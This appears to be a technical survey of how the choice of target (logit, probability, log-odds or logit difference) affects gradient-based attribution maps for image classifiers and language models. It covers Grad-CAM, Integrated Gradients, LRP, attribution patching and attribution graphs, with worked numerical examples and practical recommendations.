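Grad-CAM's averaging and weighting steps are both linear, so the map follows the same formula as the gradient. This holds at any layer, and also for HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies gradients and activations position by position without averaging.

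Cai illustrates the effect with a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. With ResNet-18, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlights the dog, while the probability map does not. The "tiger cat" map minus the "boxer" map is negative wherever the dog supports "boxer" more strongly than "tiger cat", and Grad-CAM hides negative values.

The same subtraction can remove evidence that a reader might expect to see. Suppose a model gives 60% to "tiger cat", 39% to another cat class and 1% to "boxer". The animal's face scores 10 in the logit maps of both cat classes and 0 in the boxer's, while its stripes score 3 for "tiger cat" and 0 for the others. In the probability map for "tiger cat", the face scores 0.6 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.06 and the stripes score 0.6 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.72. The face dominated the logit map but nearly vanishes here because it does not help distinguish the two cat classes. This is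 reasonable for explaining the choice between cats, but it does not show that the model does not need the face.

Cai also gives an example of saturation in which ResNet-18 classifies a photograph as an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The probability map does not highlight the animal, and Cai attributes this to the shrinking weights pₖ. But Cai rescales each map before displaying it, which should undo any uniform shrinkage. Rounding is a more likely cause, perhaps together with the small constant that software often adds to avoid dividing by zero.

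Cai's remedy is to differentiate fᵢ + log pᵢ, a target called ReST. When a prediction is confident, the log-probability saturates and ReST keeps almost the same gradient as the plain logit. However, ReST brings back the shift problem. In the three-class example, adding 5x₂ to every logit changes its gradient at (1, 1) from (2.670, −0.245) to (2.670, 4.755).

### Comparisons on image classifiers

Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities but suggest logits may work better for methods prone to saturation, such as Grad-CAM. They object on principle to using logits for Integrated Gradients, because of the shift. Three later studies compared the targets experimentally.

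Cai compared logits with probabilities on ResNet-18, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and explaining the class that the network predicted. Logits did slightly better on five of six measures. When the network was given only the parts of the image that the map highlighted, its probability for the class fell by an average of 30.2% with logit maps and 32.6% with probability maps. When those parts were masked instead, it fell by an average of 42.2% with logit maps and 38.9% with probability maps. Probabilities did slightly better on the sixth measure, coherency, which compares the original map with a new one computed from the highlighted parts alone.

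ReST appeared to do much better than either, with falls of 18.7% and 51.9%, but its maps also had about 40% more total intensity than the logit maps. A map that covers more of the image preserves more when kept and destroys more when masked, so part of the gain may not come from choosing better pixels. Cai acknowledges that a fake method giving nearly every pixel the same weight can score almost perfectly on several of these measures. It is also somewhat unclear which method produced the ReST figures, because Cai labels them Grad-CAM but all six match those reported elsewhere in the paper for ShapleyCAM, which also uses second derivatives.

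For one path method, however, differentiating probabilities worked better than differentiating logits. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, modify Integrated Gradients so that the path from a black image to the real one adds broad structure before fine detail. They tested three classifiers on each of three datasets: ImageNet, a set of pet photographs and a set of flower photographs. Their main measure, DiffID, scores the model's confidence as pixels are added in order of importance, then subtracts the score obtained as pixels are removed in that order, so higher is better. With probabilities, the method averaged about 0.405. Switching to logits lowered the score in all nine settings, by 0.129 on average, or nearly a third.

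Kim and colleagues report that the change did not alter the ranking of methods. They describe rerunning only their own method, but the ranking could have stayed the same only if they also reran the competitors with logits. Their method's average would have fallen to about 0.276, well below the roughly 0.39 that the closest competitor, Blur Integrated Gradients, achieved with probabilities.

They blame "saturated logits" for very small or unstable gradients, but by the formulas the probability saturates, while a logit can keep rising after the model is practically certain. Saturation may be an advantage of using probabilities here. A path method's attributions add up to the total change in its target, so probability attributions divide up the change in confidence, which DiffID also measures. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (5, 1) in the three-class example, the first class's probability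 reaches 0.982 by the halfway point. About 97% of the total probability attribution therefore comes from the first half of the path, compared with exactly half of the logit attribution. Using the logit gives the later images as much influence as the earlier ones, even though the later images hardly affect the prediction.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tried to create cases where the correct attribution is known. They trained networks on data in which some images carried a watermark and a false label, until the watermark alone could trigger the false prediction. A faithful attribution map for that prediction should highlight the watermark. To test a map, they replaced its highest-ranked pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean image and counted how often the network still predicted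 the false class. They also measured how much of the watermark those highest-ranked pixels covered.

They compared nine attribution methods on small photographs, traffic signs and ImageNet. Grad-CAM and a related method tended to do better with probabilities, and the path methods did better with logits. For plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a guided version of Grad-CAM, the better target varied, although using logits usually located the watermark more accurately. These results are the reverse of what Cai found for Grad-CAM and what Kim and colleagues found for their path method.

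Differences between the test images may explain the disagreement over Grad-CAM. A watermarked photograph still contains an object from its true class, which is probably the main rival to the false class. Subtracting the rival's map removes the object and leaves the watermark, which the benchmark rewards. In an ordinary photograph, the main rivals are often similar classes, and subtracting their maps removes features they share with the predicted class. This lowers the score on Cai's measures, because masking a whole cat usually lowers the probability of "tiger cat" more than masking only its stripes. Saturation is a less likely explanation, since it does not change the ranking of pixels in a single image unless rounding interferes.

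The disagreement over path methods is harder to explain. DiffID measures confidence, which could favour attributions computed from probabilities. But Yang and colleagues also scored the maps by changes in logits and by changes in probabilities, and within each dataset, each method did better with the same target under both scores. A match between the target and the score is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the disagreement. The studies also used different path methods and ways of replacing pixels, and neither study varied these separately from the target.

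Yang and colleagues suggest that logits locate the watermark better because they preserve a class's activations before normalisation. Logits do preserve them, but those activations can include a part shared by all classes that has no effect on the prediction, so it is not clear why they should help. Yang and colleagues attribute the narrower gap between the two targets with more classes to the growing denominator of the softmax, but the denominator alone cannot change the pattern of a map. Apart from scale, the probability map differs from the logit map by the average of the rival classes' gradients, weighted by their shares qₖ. With more classes, those shares may be spread over many rivals whose gradients partly cancel, which would narrow the gap. If one rival holds nearly all the remaining probability, the gap can be as large with a thousand classes as with ten. The three datasets also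 differ in image size and content, so the trend may not come from the number of classes at all.

Yang and colleagues also tested a contrastive target, which compares the explained class with others. For path methods, it did about as well as the logit. Their discussion and summary are inconsistent about whether it also worked well for Grad-CAM. If the contrast is between logits, it subtracts the other classes' logits without saturating. The result for path methods would then suggest that probabilities did worse in this benchmark because of how they weight the images along the path, rather than because they subtract the other classes.

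## When practitioners have to use logit gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid tools based on logit gradients. If that is unavoidable, they recommend using such tools only on models trained with score matching, which fits a model's gradients to the distribution of the data, or with a penalty on large gradients. They do not say when logit gradients are unavoidable, but the most likely cases are predictions so confident that the probability gradient vanishes, methods that cannot pass through softmax, software that exposes only a single logit, and models with no softmax.

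### Near-certain predictions

In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret note that loss gradients are close to zero for very confident predictions, so noise, for instance from stochastic training, can dominate them. Rounding is probably a more serious problem than noise in the weights, because it can remove some terms of the gradient and leave others. Noise in the weights reaches the loss gradient through the logit gradients, so the factor 1 − pᵢ shrinks it along with the signal.

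Half precision, a common 16-bit format, keeps 11 significant binary digits. Just below 1, neighbouring numbers are 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) apart, so any probability above about 0.99976 rounds to exactly 1. With only two classes, this happens when the logits differ by more than about 8.3.

In the three-class example at (5, 1), the first class's probability is 0.99983. Backpropagation multiplies the three logits' gradients by p₁(1 − p₁), −p₁p₂ and −p₁p₃, which are 0.000169, −0.000123 and −0.000045. If the software stores the probabilities in half precision, p₁ rounds to 1 and the first factor becomes 0, while the other two stay nonzero. The computed gradient is then (0, −0.000123) instead of (0.000338, −0.000123), so the heat map shows only x₂, although x₁ has nearly three times the effect. Once the first logit's lead exceeds about 17, the other classes' probabilities also round to zero and the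 map is blank.

The other common 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps only 8 significant bits and rounds probabilities above about 0.998 to 1. Converting the logits to 32 bits before applying softmax restores the missing term in the example, but the failure returns when the lead reaches about 17.

Practitioners who have to use logit gradients can use a logit difference or the log-odds instead of a single logit. A logit difference multiplies the two logits' gradients by exactly 1 and −1, so these factors add no rounding error. The log-odds of a token multiply the gradient of that token's logit by 1, however confident the model is. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses the same property to trace a language model's predictions back to its training data, a task in which the cross-entropy gradient also vanishes for confidently predicted tokens.

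Grad-CAM, which requires only one gradient, also works with these targets. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) applies it to a class's logit minus the mean, the maximum or the log-sum-exp of the other logits. The paper recommends the log-sum-exp version, which is the log-odds, when one rival class dominates.

Switching to logits does not help if the saturation is inside the network. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output stops changing once the sum of its two inputs exceeds 1. When both inputs equal 1, the gradient is zero, and setting either one to 0 does not change the output. If hidden layers behave like this, the gradients of every target computed from the logits lose the same information. Path methods can recover it by following the output from a reference input to the real one. DeepLIFT,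 which the paper proposes, compares the activations at those two inputs in a single backward pass.

### Methods that stop before softmax

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score of the class being explained, divides it among the units of the layer below, and repeats this down to the input. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, describes the method's conservation property, which means that the relevance values of the inputs add up to approximately the starting score. LRP needs a suitable rule for each type of layer, and softmax is difficult to handle.

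*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for starting from the logit in its propagation method for language models. A rule based on the derivatives of softmax passes back almost nothing when the model is confident. Any error at softmax also spreads through the whole network, because no linear connection bypasses that step.

They acknowledge that their method therefore misses components that work by suppressing competing answers. In one experiment, they restored a model's components in order of attributed importance. The probability of the correct answer rose above 140% of its original value, then fell as they restored components that lowered it. They attribute this fall partly to the method explaining logits instead of probabilities.

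Shrikumar and colleagues also prefer the layer before softmax or a sigmoid, because DeepLIFT's contributions must add up to the change in the output. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier has the logit x₁ + x₂ and the reference input is (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5. At (10, 0), x₁ receives the whole increase in probability of almost 0.5. At (20, 20), each input receives about 0.25, so the score of x₁ is halved even though x₁ contributes twice as much to the logit.

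These are good reasons not to start from a probability, but they do not require starting from one logit. After the forward pass, the usual LRP rules divide relevance in fixed proportions, so a practitioner can compute signed maps for two classes and subtract them. Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the mean contribution to all classes. An earlier paper on DeepLIFT, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), makes the same correction in the weights of the last layer:

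w̄ₖ = wₖ − (1/C) Σⱼ wⱼ

The edit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged and gives a score of zero to any unit that contributes equally to every class. It also works for plain gradients. Each edited logit equals the original minus the mean logit, apart from a constant, so software that can only differentiate one logit returns the gradient of this centred logit.

The choice of starting score can matter a great deal for methods whose relevance must add up to that score. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, report that GPT-2's raw logits are around −100. Starting from these logits made the total relevance negative on 99.5% of examples and inverted the heat maps. An LRP method for transformers scored 6% on their faithfulness test, where chance is about 50%. They instead used the centred logit, or a logit difference where the task had a natural alternative answer.

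Subtraction fails if a method discards negative values during backpropagation. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) finds that backpropagating from the softmax output easily produces contrastive maps with many methods, but that some methods need changes, such as removing a step that sets negative values to zero.

Some propagation rules can pass through softmax. *DeltaTrace* (2026) derives one from the whole change between a reference input and the real one. For each class k, it divides the change in probability by the change in log-probability:

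ℓₖ = Δpₖ / Δlog pₖ

The log-probability of class i then has a slope of 1 − ℓᵢ/Σⱼℓⱼ with respect to its own logit and −ℓₖ/Σⱼℓⱼ with respect to the logit of another class k. In the three-class example, the slopes from (0, 0) to (5, 1) are about 0.116, −0.061 and −0.055. Multiplying them by the changes in the logits (10, 1 and 0) attributes 1.16 to x₁ and −0.06 to x₂. Together, these account for the full rise in the log-probability. Because the slopes sum to zero, adding the same constant to every logit has no effect on the attributions. The slopes also stay well above rounding error, even though the prediction is almost certain.

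### Software defaults and restricted models

Practitioners probably use logit gradients more often out of convention than necessity. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) uses log-probabilities but calls logit gradients the more common choice in research on explanations. Many users also accept whichever output their software differentiates by default.

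In pytorch-grad-cam's tutorial *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models*, the usual target for classifiers is one class's logit. Developers at Idiap, a research institute, note in their code that the library defaults to the logit of the highest-scoring class. The library also offers a softmax target and accepts user-written functions. Another of its tutorials, *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, computes the map from a logit but scores it by the change in probability, as Srinivas and Fleuret recommend for removal tests.

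Like Simonyan and colleagues, the library's developers chose the logit to look only for positive evidence for a class. The example photograph contains cats and remote controls, and a probability map for "remote control" would count evidence for cats as evidence against remote controls. That is a reasonable concern, but with many classes the centred logit serves the same purpose and also removes the part of the logit that all classes share.

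Other libraries have different defaults. The table adds Captum for PyTorch models, MONAI for medical images, and three libraries whose examples use TensorFlow or Keras (Xplique from DEEL-AI, iNNvestigate, and SignXAI, as described in its *TensorFlow Implementation*).

| Library | What the documented default or example differentiates |
|---|---|
| pytorch-grad-cam | One class's logit |
| Captum | The chosen entry of whatever the supplied function returns |
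| MONAI (class activation maps) | One class's entry in the network's output, which the code treats as logits |
| Xplique (DEEL-AI) | The output of the last layer, unless the user selects another layer |
| iNNvestigate | A logit, after the example code removes the softmax layer |
| SignXAI | A logit, with a utility for removing softmax |

With Captum and Xplique, the same command can explain a logit for one model and a probability for another. Most PyTorch classifiers return logits because the standard loss function takes them as input, but the toy classifier in Captum's *Integrated Gradients* tutorial ends in softmax, so its target is a probability.

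These defaults are easy to change. Captum accepts the model's forward function "or any modification of it", so a user can wrap the model in a function that returns a logit difference. If a closed tool can draw a gradient map for any class, the user can get the same result by subtracting one map from another, as long as the maps keep their signs. Captum's saliency method returns absolute values unless the user turns that option off. In the three-class example, if a shift of −5x₂ changes the first two logit gradients to (2, −5) and (0, −4), subtracting them gives the correct (2, −1), but subtracting their absolute values gives (2, 1), which has the wrong sign for x₂. If a model returns only probabilities, the user can recover the logit difference by computing log pᵢ − log pₖ.

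Practitioners have to use logit gradients when an exported softmax classifier returns only one logit. They then cannot compute a difference, a centred logit or a probability, and a path method would also attribute the part that all the logits share. If a separate service returns probabilities without gradients, they can cover parts of the image one at a time and record how the probability changes, which takes one forward pass per part. Otherwise, the best solution is to ask the provider for a new export, either with all the logits or with centred weights in the last layer.

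Srinivas and Fleuret's recommendation applies most directly to this case, but few practitioners in this position could follow it. Anyone who can retrain the model can also get its other logits, so they don't need to rely on a single one. The recommendation could help a customer who can choose between models but can't control what they expose, if the recommended models do give better maps. Even then, Srinivas and Fleuret expect these models' gradients to describe the data distribution more reliably, and say the gradients are "not directly related to the discriminative model".

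### Outputs without a softmax

Logit gradients are appropriate for regression models and for classifiers that apply a separate sigmoid to each label, because the predictions determine the raw outputs. For a single image, a label's probability gives the same map as its logit, but the probability's gradient can vanish, so the logit is the better choice. The shift is no reason to prefer a specially trained model in these cases. To explain a "no" from a yes-or-no classifier with one logit, the user only has to reverse the gradient's sign.

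A reward model gives an answer to a prompt a single score r. Developers usually train it on people's choices between two answers, a and b, to the same prompt, and the model's probability that people prefer a is the sigmoid of r(a) − r(b). Adding any function of the prompt to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a heat map of r over the words of the prompt has the same weakness as one of a single logit under softmax. Differentiating r(a) − r(b) instead removes this weakness. A heat map over the words of one answer does not have it, because the added function does not depend on the answer.

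### Choosing and checking a target

Experiments on image classifiers disagree about which target works best. For language models, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that the logit difference was generally the best of three training losses for a method that learns its attributions, but by default the method's evaluation also uses logit differences. It therefore seems sensible to choose the target by the question the map has to answer:

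1. If no softmax follows the output, differentiate the raw output. To explain a reward model's preference, use the difference between the two rewards.
2. If the question concerns a particular alternative, such as "why a wolf and not a husky?", use the difference between the two logits.
3. If no alternative stands out, use the log-odds, computed directly from the logits. For a single gradient, they give the same map as the probability but do not saturate.
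4. To include features that the class shares with similar classes, use the centred logit.

With a path method, practitioners can attribute the probability if readers want to know what raised the model's reported confidence, or the log-odds if readers also want to know what kept strengthening the prediction after the model was nearly certain. With a propagation method, they can start from a logit difference or the centred logit.

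If only a single-logit map is available for a softmax classifier, the first check is to compare the gradient of that logit with the gradient of the mean logit, which takes one more backward pass for someone with access to the model. In the original three-class example, the mean-logit gradient is 0.37 times as long as the gradient of the first logit. After 5x₂ is added to every logit, the two are almost equally long, a strong sign that the map mostly shows what the logits have in common. A small ratio is reassuring but does not rule out a single important rival class, so the user should also compare the map with one for the log-odds. A removal test scored by probability can then check whether the map matches the model's behaviour, and repeating the map with slightly noisy inputs can reveal small, rapid fluctuations in the gradient.

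The caption of any published attribution map should state the target. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to the same generated tokens and changed only the target. The rankings of the prompt's tokens correlated at 0.57 between the logit and the log-probability, 0.62 between the logit and the probability, and 0.47 between the log-probability and the probability. The log-probability and the probability would give identical rankings with a single gradient, but not with a path method such as Integrated Gradients. Some of the disagreement may be numerical error, since the model ran in bfloat16 and Nguyen found that its attributions often failed to add up to the change in the logit.

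The caption should give the target as a formula and name any comparison class. It should also give the predicted probability, the numerical precision, and the reference input if the method uses one. It should say whether the software took absolute values, discarded negative values or rescaled the map. If the target was a single logit from a softmax classifier, the caption should include the result of the mean-logit check or say that the check was not possible.

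## Logit gradients in language models

At each step, a language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, which often contains 50,000 or more words and word fragments. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token, so the shift affects language models too. It may matter more for them than for image classifiers, because training with Adam can leave all the token vectors with a large common component.

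Researchers use gradients to find which prompt tokens or internal components drove a prediction. Each prompt token enters the network as an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so its gradient is also a vector. Gradient times input takes the dot product of the two to give the token a single score. In a transformer, the standard architecture, the internal components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward neurons. Each component adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. At the end, the model rescales this vector and takes its dot product with each vocabulary token's unembedding vector (the weight vector wₖ of a classifier's last layer) to get that token's logit.

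Because the residual stream is a sum, the dot product of a component's output with an unembedding vector gives the component's direct contribution to that logit. Jantsch and colleagues note that this leaves out the component's effects through later layers, so it is little use for studying early components. A gradient includes those indirect effects, but is strictly accurate only for small changes.

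### Attribution patching

To measure a component's effect directly, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on one prompt, replace the component's activation with its value from a similar prompt, and record how the output changes. Each component needs its own forward pass. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaced these runs with a linear approximation:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", and on a corrupted one in which Mary gives the bag. Store the activations from both runs.
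2. Choose a target M, such as Mary's logit minus John's, and backpropagate from it once in the corrupted run. This gives the gradient of M with respect to every activation.
3. For each component, subtract the corrupted activation from the clean one to get the difference δ.
4. Take the dot product ∇M · δ, which estimates how much M would rise if the clean activation replaced the corrupted one.

The approximation needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole model. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) used it to score the connections between components. They recovered known circuits, which are sets of connected components that account for some behaviour, better than earlier methods that ran the patches one by one.

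The approximation assumes that M changes linearly with the activation. Suppose a component's activation a affects the logit difference only through a later attention head, which divides its attention between two positions and contributes 4σ(a), where σ is the sigmoid function. If a is −4 in the corrupted run and 4 in the clean run, the contribution rises from 0.07 to 3.93, so the true effect of the patch is 3.86. But the gradient at −4 is only 0.071. Multiplying it by the difference of 8 gives an estimate of 0.57, about 15% of the true effect. Starting from the clean run gives the same error, because the gradient at 4 is also 0.071. The approximation can also overestimate the effect. If a starts at 0 and the patch raises it to 8, the estimate is 8 but the true effect is about 2.

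The target in this example is already a logit difference, so saturation in the final softmax does not cause the error. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum et al., 2024) identifies two failures that make attribution patching overlook important components. Either the activations lie in a region where the gradient does not represent the effect of the patch, as happens here, or effects cancel each other.

Two changes make the estimate more accurate. Adding the second-order Taylor term, ½δ²M″(a), raises it from 0.57 to 2.74. Averaging the gradient over ten evenly spaced points between −4 and 4 instead gives 3.86, which is correct to two decimals. The second method is Integrated Gradients applied to an activation rather than an input.

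Path averaging needs a starting point. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post in favour of using the method on internal activations, considers zero and the average activation over a dataset, but finds no principled way to choose between them. When researchers compare an original prompt with a corrupted one, they can use the corrupted run as the starting point, but the result then depends on how they corrupted the prompt. One reader of the post also doubted that attributions should add up to the total change, one of the properties used to justify the method. Another pointed out that a single real ablation takes less compute than a path of gradients. Path averaging therefore saves time only when researchers want to estimate very many effects at once.

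### Choosing the tokens to compare

The usual target is the difference between the logits of a correct and an incorrect answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends this difference over the log-probability, which can saturate and also rises when a patch boosts both answers. It also recommends the difference over the probability, because most effects of patches are roughly additive in the logits and the exponential exaggerates those near a threshold. *How to think about activation patching* adds that the difference controls for circuits that determine whether the model outputs a name at all. These reasons concern experimental design, but the subtraction also cancels any shift common to both logits.

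The control has a drawback, since a researcher may want to know why the model produces a name at all. Suppose Mary's logit is 3, John's is 2, and the other 49,998 tokens together have the same probability as John. Mary's probability is then 0.576. The table shows how much each target changes when a component alters some of the logits by 2.

| What the component does | Mary's logit | Mary's logit minus the mean | Mary's logit minus John's | Mary's log-odds | Mary's new probability |
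|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises every logit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.576 |
| Raises both names | 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.705 |
| Lowers John | 0 | 0.00 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.705 |
| Raises Mary | 2 | 2.00 | 2 | 2 | 0.909 |

A component that promotes both names and one that suppresses John raise Mary's probability equally, but the logit difference gives credit only to the one that suppresses John. The centred logit gives credit almost only to the one that promotes both names, because John's logit has a weight of just 1/50,000 in the mean over the vocabulary. The log-odds give both components equal credit. Mary's raw logit gives no credit for suppressing John, and it gives full credit for raising every logit by the same amount, which does not change the probabilities.

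Some behaviours have no natural pair of answers to compare. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies one such behaviour, anchoring, so its target has to represent more than a choice between two names. The paper checks that the target tracks anchoring before computing attributions. This is a sensible precaution that few gradient methods require.

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, use the centred logit. The method describes the model's computation in terms of features from transcoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to reproduce the output of the feed-forward layers with few active units. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* how their open-source library implements the method. The library runs the prompt, then holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values from that run. The input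 to each feature is then a linear function of the earlier features, so one backward pass from a feature or logit gives the exact direct effect of everything before it.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the algorithm, starts the backward pass from a logit with the token's unembedding vector minus the mean unembedding vector. *Not Just a Black Box* makes the same correction in a classifier's last layer. With this correction, adding the same constant to every logit has no effect on the graph. By default, circuit-tracer attributes the most likely next tokens, stopping at ten or once they cover 95% of the probability. It also accepts a difference between logits, which is better for finding components that suppress a particular rival token.

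Freezing removes the curvature error from the direct effects but leaves part of the model unexplained. An attribution graph can show what an attention head moved from "John" to the last position, but not why the head attended to "John". Hanna and colleagues add that the transcoders' errors can account for much of the flow through a graph.

*ADAG* (2026), a pipeline that automatically describes attribution graphs, backpropagates from the sum of the k highest logits. Unlike a logit difference, this sum picks out components that promote the top candidates as a group. A component that raises one of these logits and lowers another by the same amount scores zero. Unless the logits are centred, the sum also includes k times any offset common to all of them.

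### Gradient estimates against real interventions

Researchers can run a more direct test on a language model than on a photograph, because they can patch the components one at a time and compare the measured effects with the estimates. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) made this comparison for 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were the Mary and John problem (known as indirect object identification, or IOI), recalling a fact, and "Greater-Than", in which the model must continue with a larger number. For the five components with the largest measured effects, they expressed the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

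Attribution patching had errors of 15% to 22% on IOI, 7% to 44% on Greater-Than and 42% to 69% on factual recall. The table shows some of these results and those of three corrections. The second-order correction adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, either once or in five smaller steps.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Path average, ten points |
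|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too slow |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |

On IOI, the corrections usually remove most of the error. On Pythia-410M, a single second-order step overshoots and more than doubles the error, because the patch is too large for a second-order approximation. Path averaging is accurate, but it is slow when each head needs its own path. Zhang and Wang estimate that it takes about 25 days of GPU time per task for models of 8 billion parameters or more.

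The results for factual recall are harder to explain. Path averaging with enough points should give exactly the measured effect of a patch, since integrating a derivative recovers the change in the function. But two different corrections agree closely with each other and are still 40% or 64% away from the measurement. The cause could be very abrupt responses that both methods miss, or a mismatch between the patch the researchers ran and the one the gradient describes, such as a difference in token positions. If the cause is a mismatch, the figures for factual recall overstate the error of attribution patching.

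Zhang and Wang also differentiated the log-probability of the correct token rather than a logit difference. Some of the curvature they measured may therefore come from the final softmax, which a logit difference would avoid. Their other measurements suggest that most of the curvature arises after the patched component rather than within it. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

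Errors this large do not necessarily make a ranking unreliable. On IOI, attribution patching found 95% of the 20 most important heads in GPT-2. However, the gradient underestimated one head's effect by a factor of 4.4, so attribution patching ranked it 27th when its measured effect ranked 7th. To find such cases without patching, Zhang and Wang divide the second-order term by the first-order estimate. In the sigmoid example this ratio is about 3.9, which clearly signals a poor estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. The ratio is therefore better for choosing which components to recheck than for deciding which to discard.

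Rechecking a few components may be enough to correct attribution patching estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that a few components account for most of the error, and that each component's error is similar across prompts of the same task. The method patches those few exactly and uses the measured errors to correct the estimates for the rest.

Even exact patching can miss a component that has a backup. Suppose two earlier positions hold the same information and a head divides its attention equally between them. Lowering one attention score moves attention to the other position without changing the head's output. The gradient with respect to either score is zero, although the head depends on the two positions together. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair.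 Its method, GIM, modifies the gradient of the attention softmax to approximate the effect of changing several scores at once.

GIM achieved the best results at the time on the circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which *MIB* (2025) introduced to compare such methods. But it did significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons on Zhang and Wang's measure. These findings are compatible. The benchmark tests whether a whole circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, so backup components count, whereas Zhang and Wang compare each score with the effect of changing one component alone. Zhang and Wang's correction also improved scores on the benchmark.

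Agreement between attribution methods is weaker evidence than either kind of test. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, scored 116 features of GPT-2 Small on film reviews with Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over combinations of other features. The three methods' rankings correlated at 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed then altered each feature and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus that of "awful". The attributions correlated with the size of this change at only 0.20 to 0.28, and none of the methods reliably predicted its direction.

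However, the attributions explained the output of a separate sentiment classifier that Xie and Al-Moubayed had trained on the features, while the interventions were evaluated by their effect on GPT-2's logits. A feature can strongly affect the classifier's output but barely affect GPT-2's logits, or vice versa, so the low correlations do not show that gradients of GPT-2's logit difference would have done as badly.

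### Propagation rules for transformers

Newer methods change the backward pass. Layer-wise Target Propagation, by Jantsch and colleagues, starts with the unembedding vector of the predicted token and carries it back through the network, with the activations fixed at their forward-pass values. At each layer, it traces the vector back through the attention heads and feed-forward neurons and adds the result to the vector. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the resulting vector. The method splits the signal, equally by default, between content paths, which carry information, and control paths, which determine what the model attends to or lets through.

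The method explains a single raw logit to avoid the problems of propagating through the final softmax. As a result, the shift can affect its attributions, and it misses components that help a token by suppressing a rival. Starting from the difference between two unembedding vectors should fix both problems without extra computation, because each step is linear in the starting vector. Jantsch and colleagues suggest a related change of target for finding inhibitory circuits but do not test it.

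The method was tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by removing either the highest-ranked prompt tokens or all the others, and recording the probability of the correct next token. The score is the probability with only the highest-ranked tokens kept minus the probability with them removed, averaged over different numbers of highest-ranked tokens, so a higher score is better.

| Method | Factual recall (Known 1000) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
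|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention weight | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Plain gradients did about as well as chance, much as Hooker and colleagues found for photographs. Integrated Gradients did considerably better but still scored below the average attention weight, which requires no gradient. The new method scored highest on all three datasets, and Jantsch and colleagues report the same ranking on five other models. However, the test replaces tokens with zero vectors, which the model was never trained on.

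For internal components, the method scored 123.5 on factual recall, against 81.4 for attribution patching. Part of this lead is questionable because the score keeps rising past 100% of the original probability, the level that a faithful reproduction of the model would restore. A ranking that restores the components promoting an answer and leaves out those suppressing it can therefore score higher than one that reproduces the model exactly. On IOI, the method scored 86.9 and attribution patching 84.4, while simply ranking attention heads by the size of their activations scored 92.9.

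Comparison with exact activation patching supports the method better. Across the 1,024 attention heads of the Llama model, the scores correlated with the measured effects on IOI at 0.80, and the two top-20 lists shared 14 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order was largely noise. The method was also faster, taking 129 seconds on the reading task compared with 5,371 for activation patching.

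Its results depend on how much weight the content paths receive. Prompt-token scores were best with 50% to 70% of the weight on content, and component scores with about 20%. Attribution graphs hold the attention patterns fixed and so omit an important part of the control side, which may be a serious problem for ranking heads.

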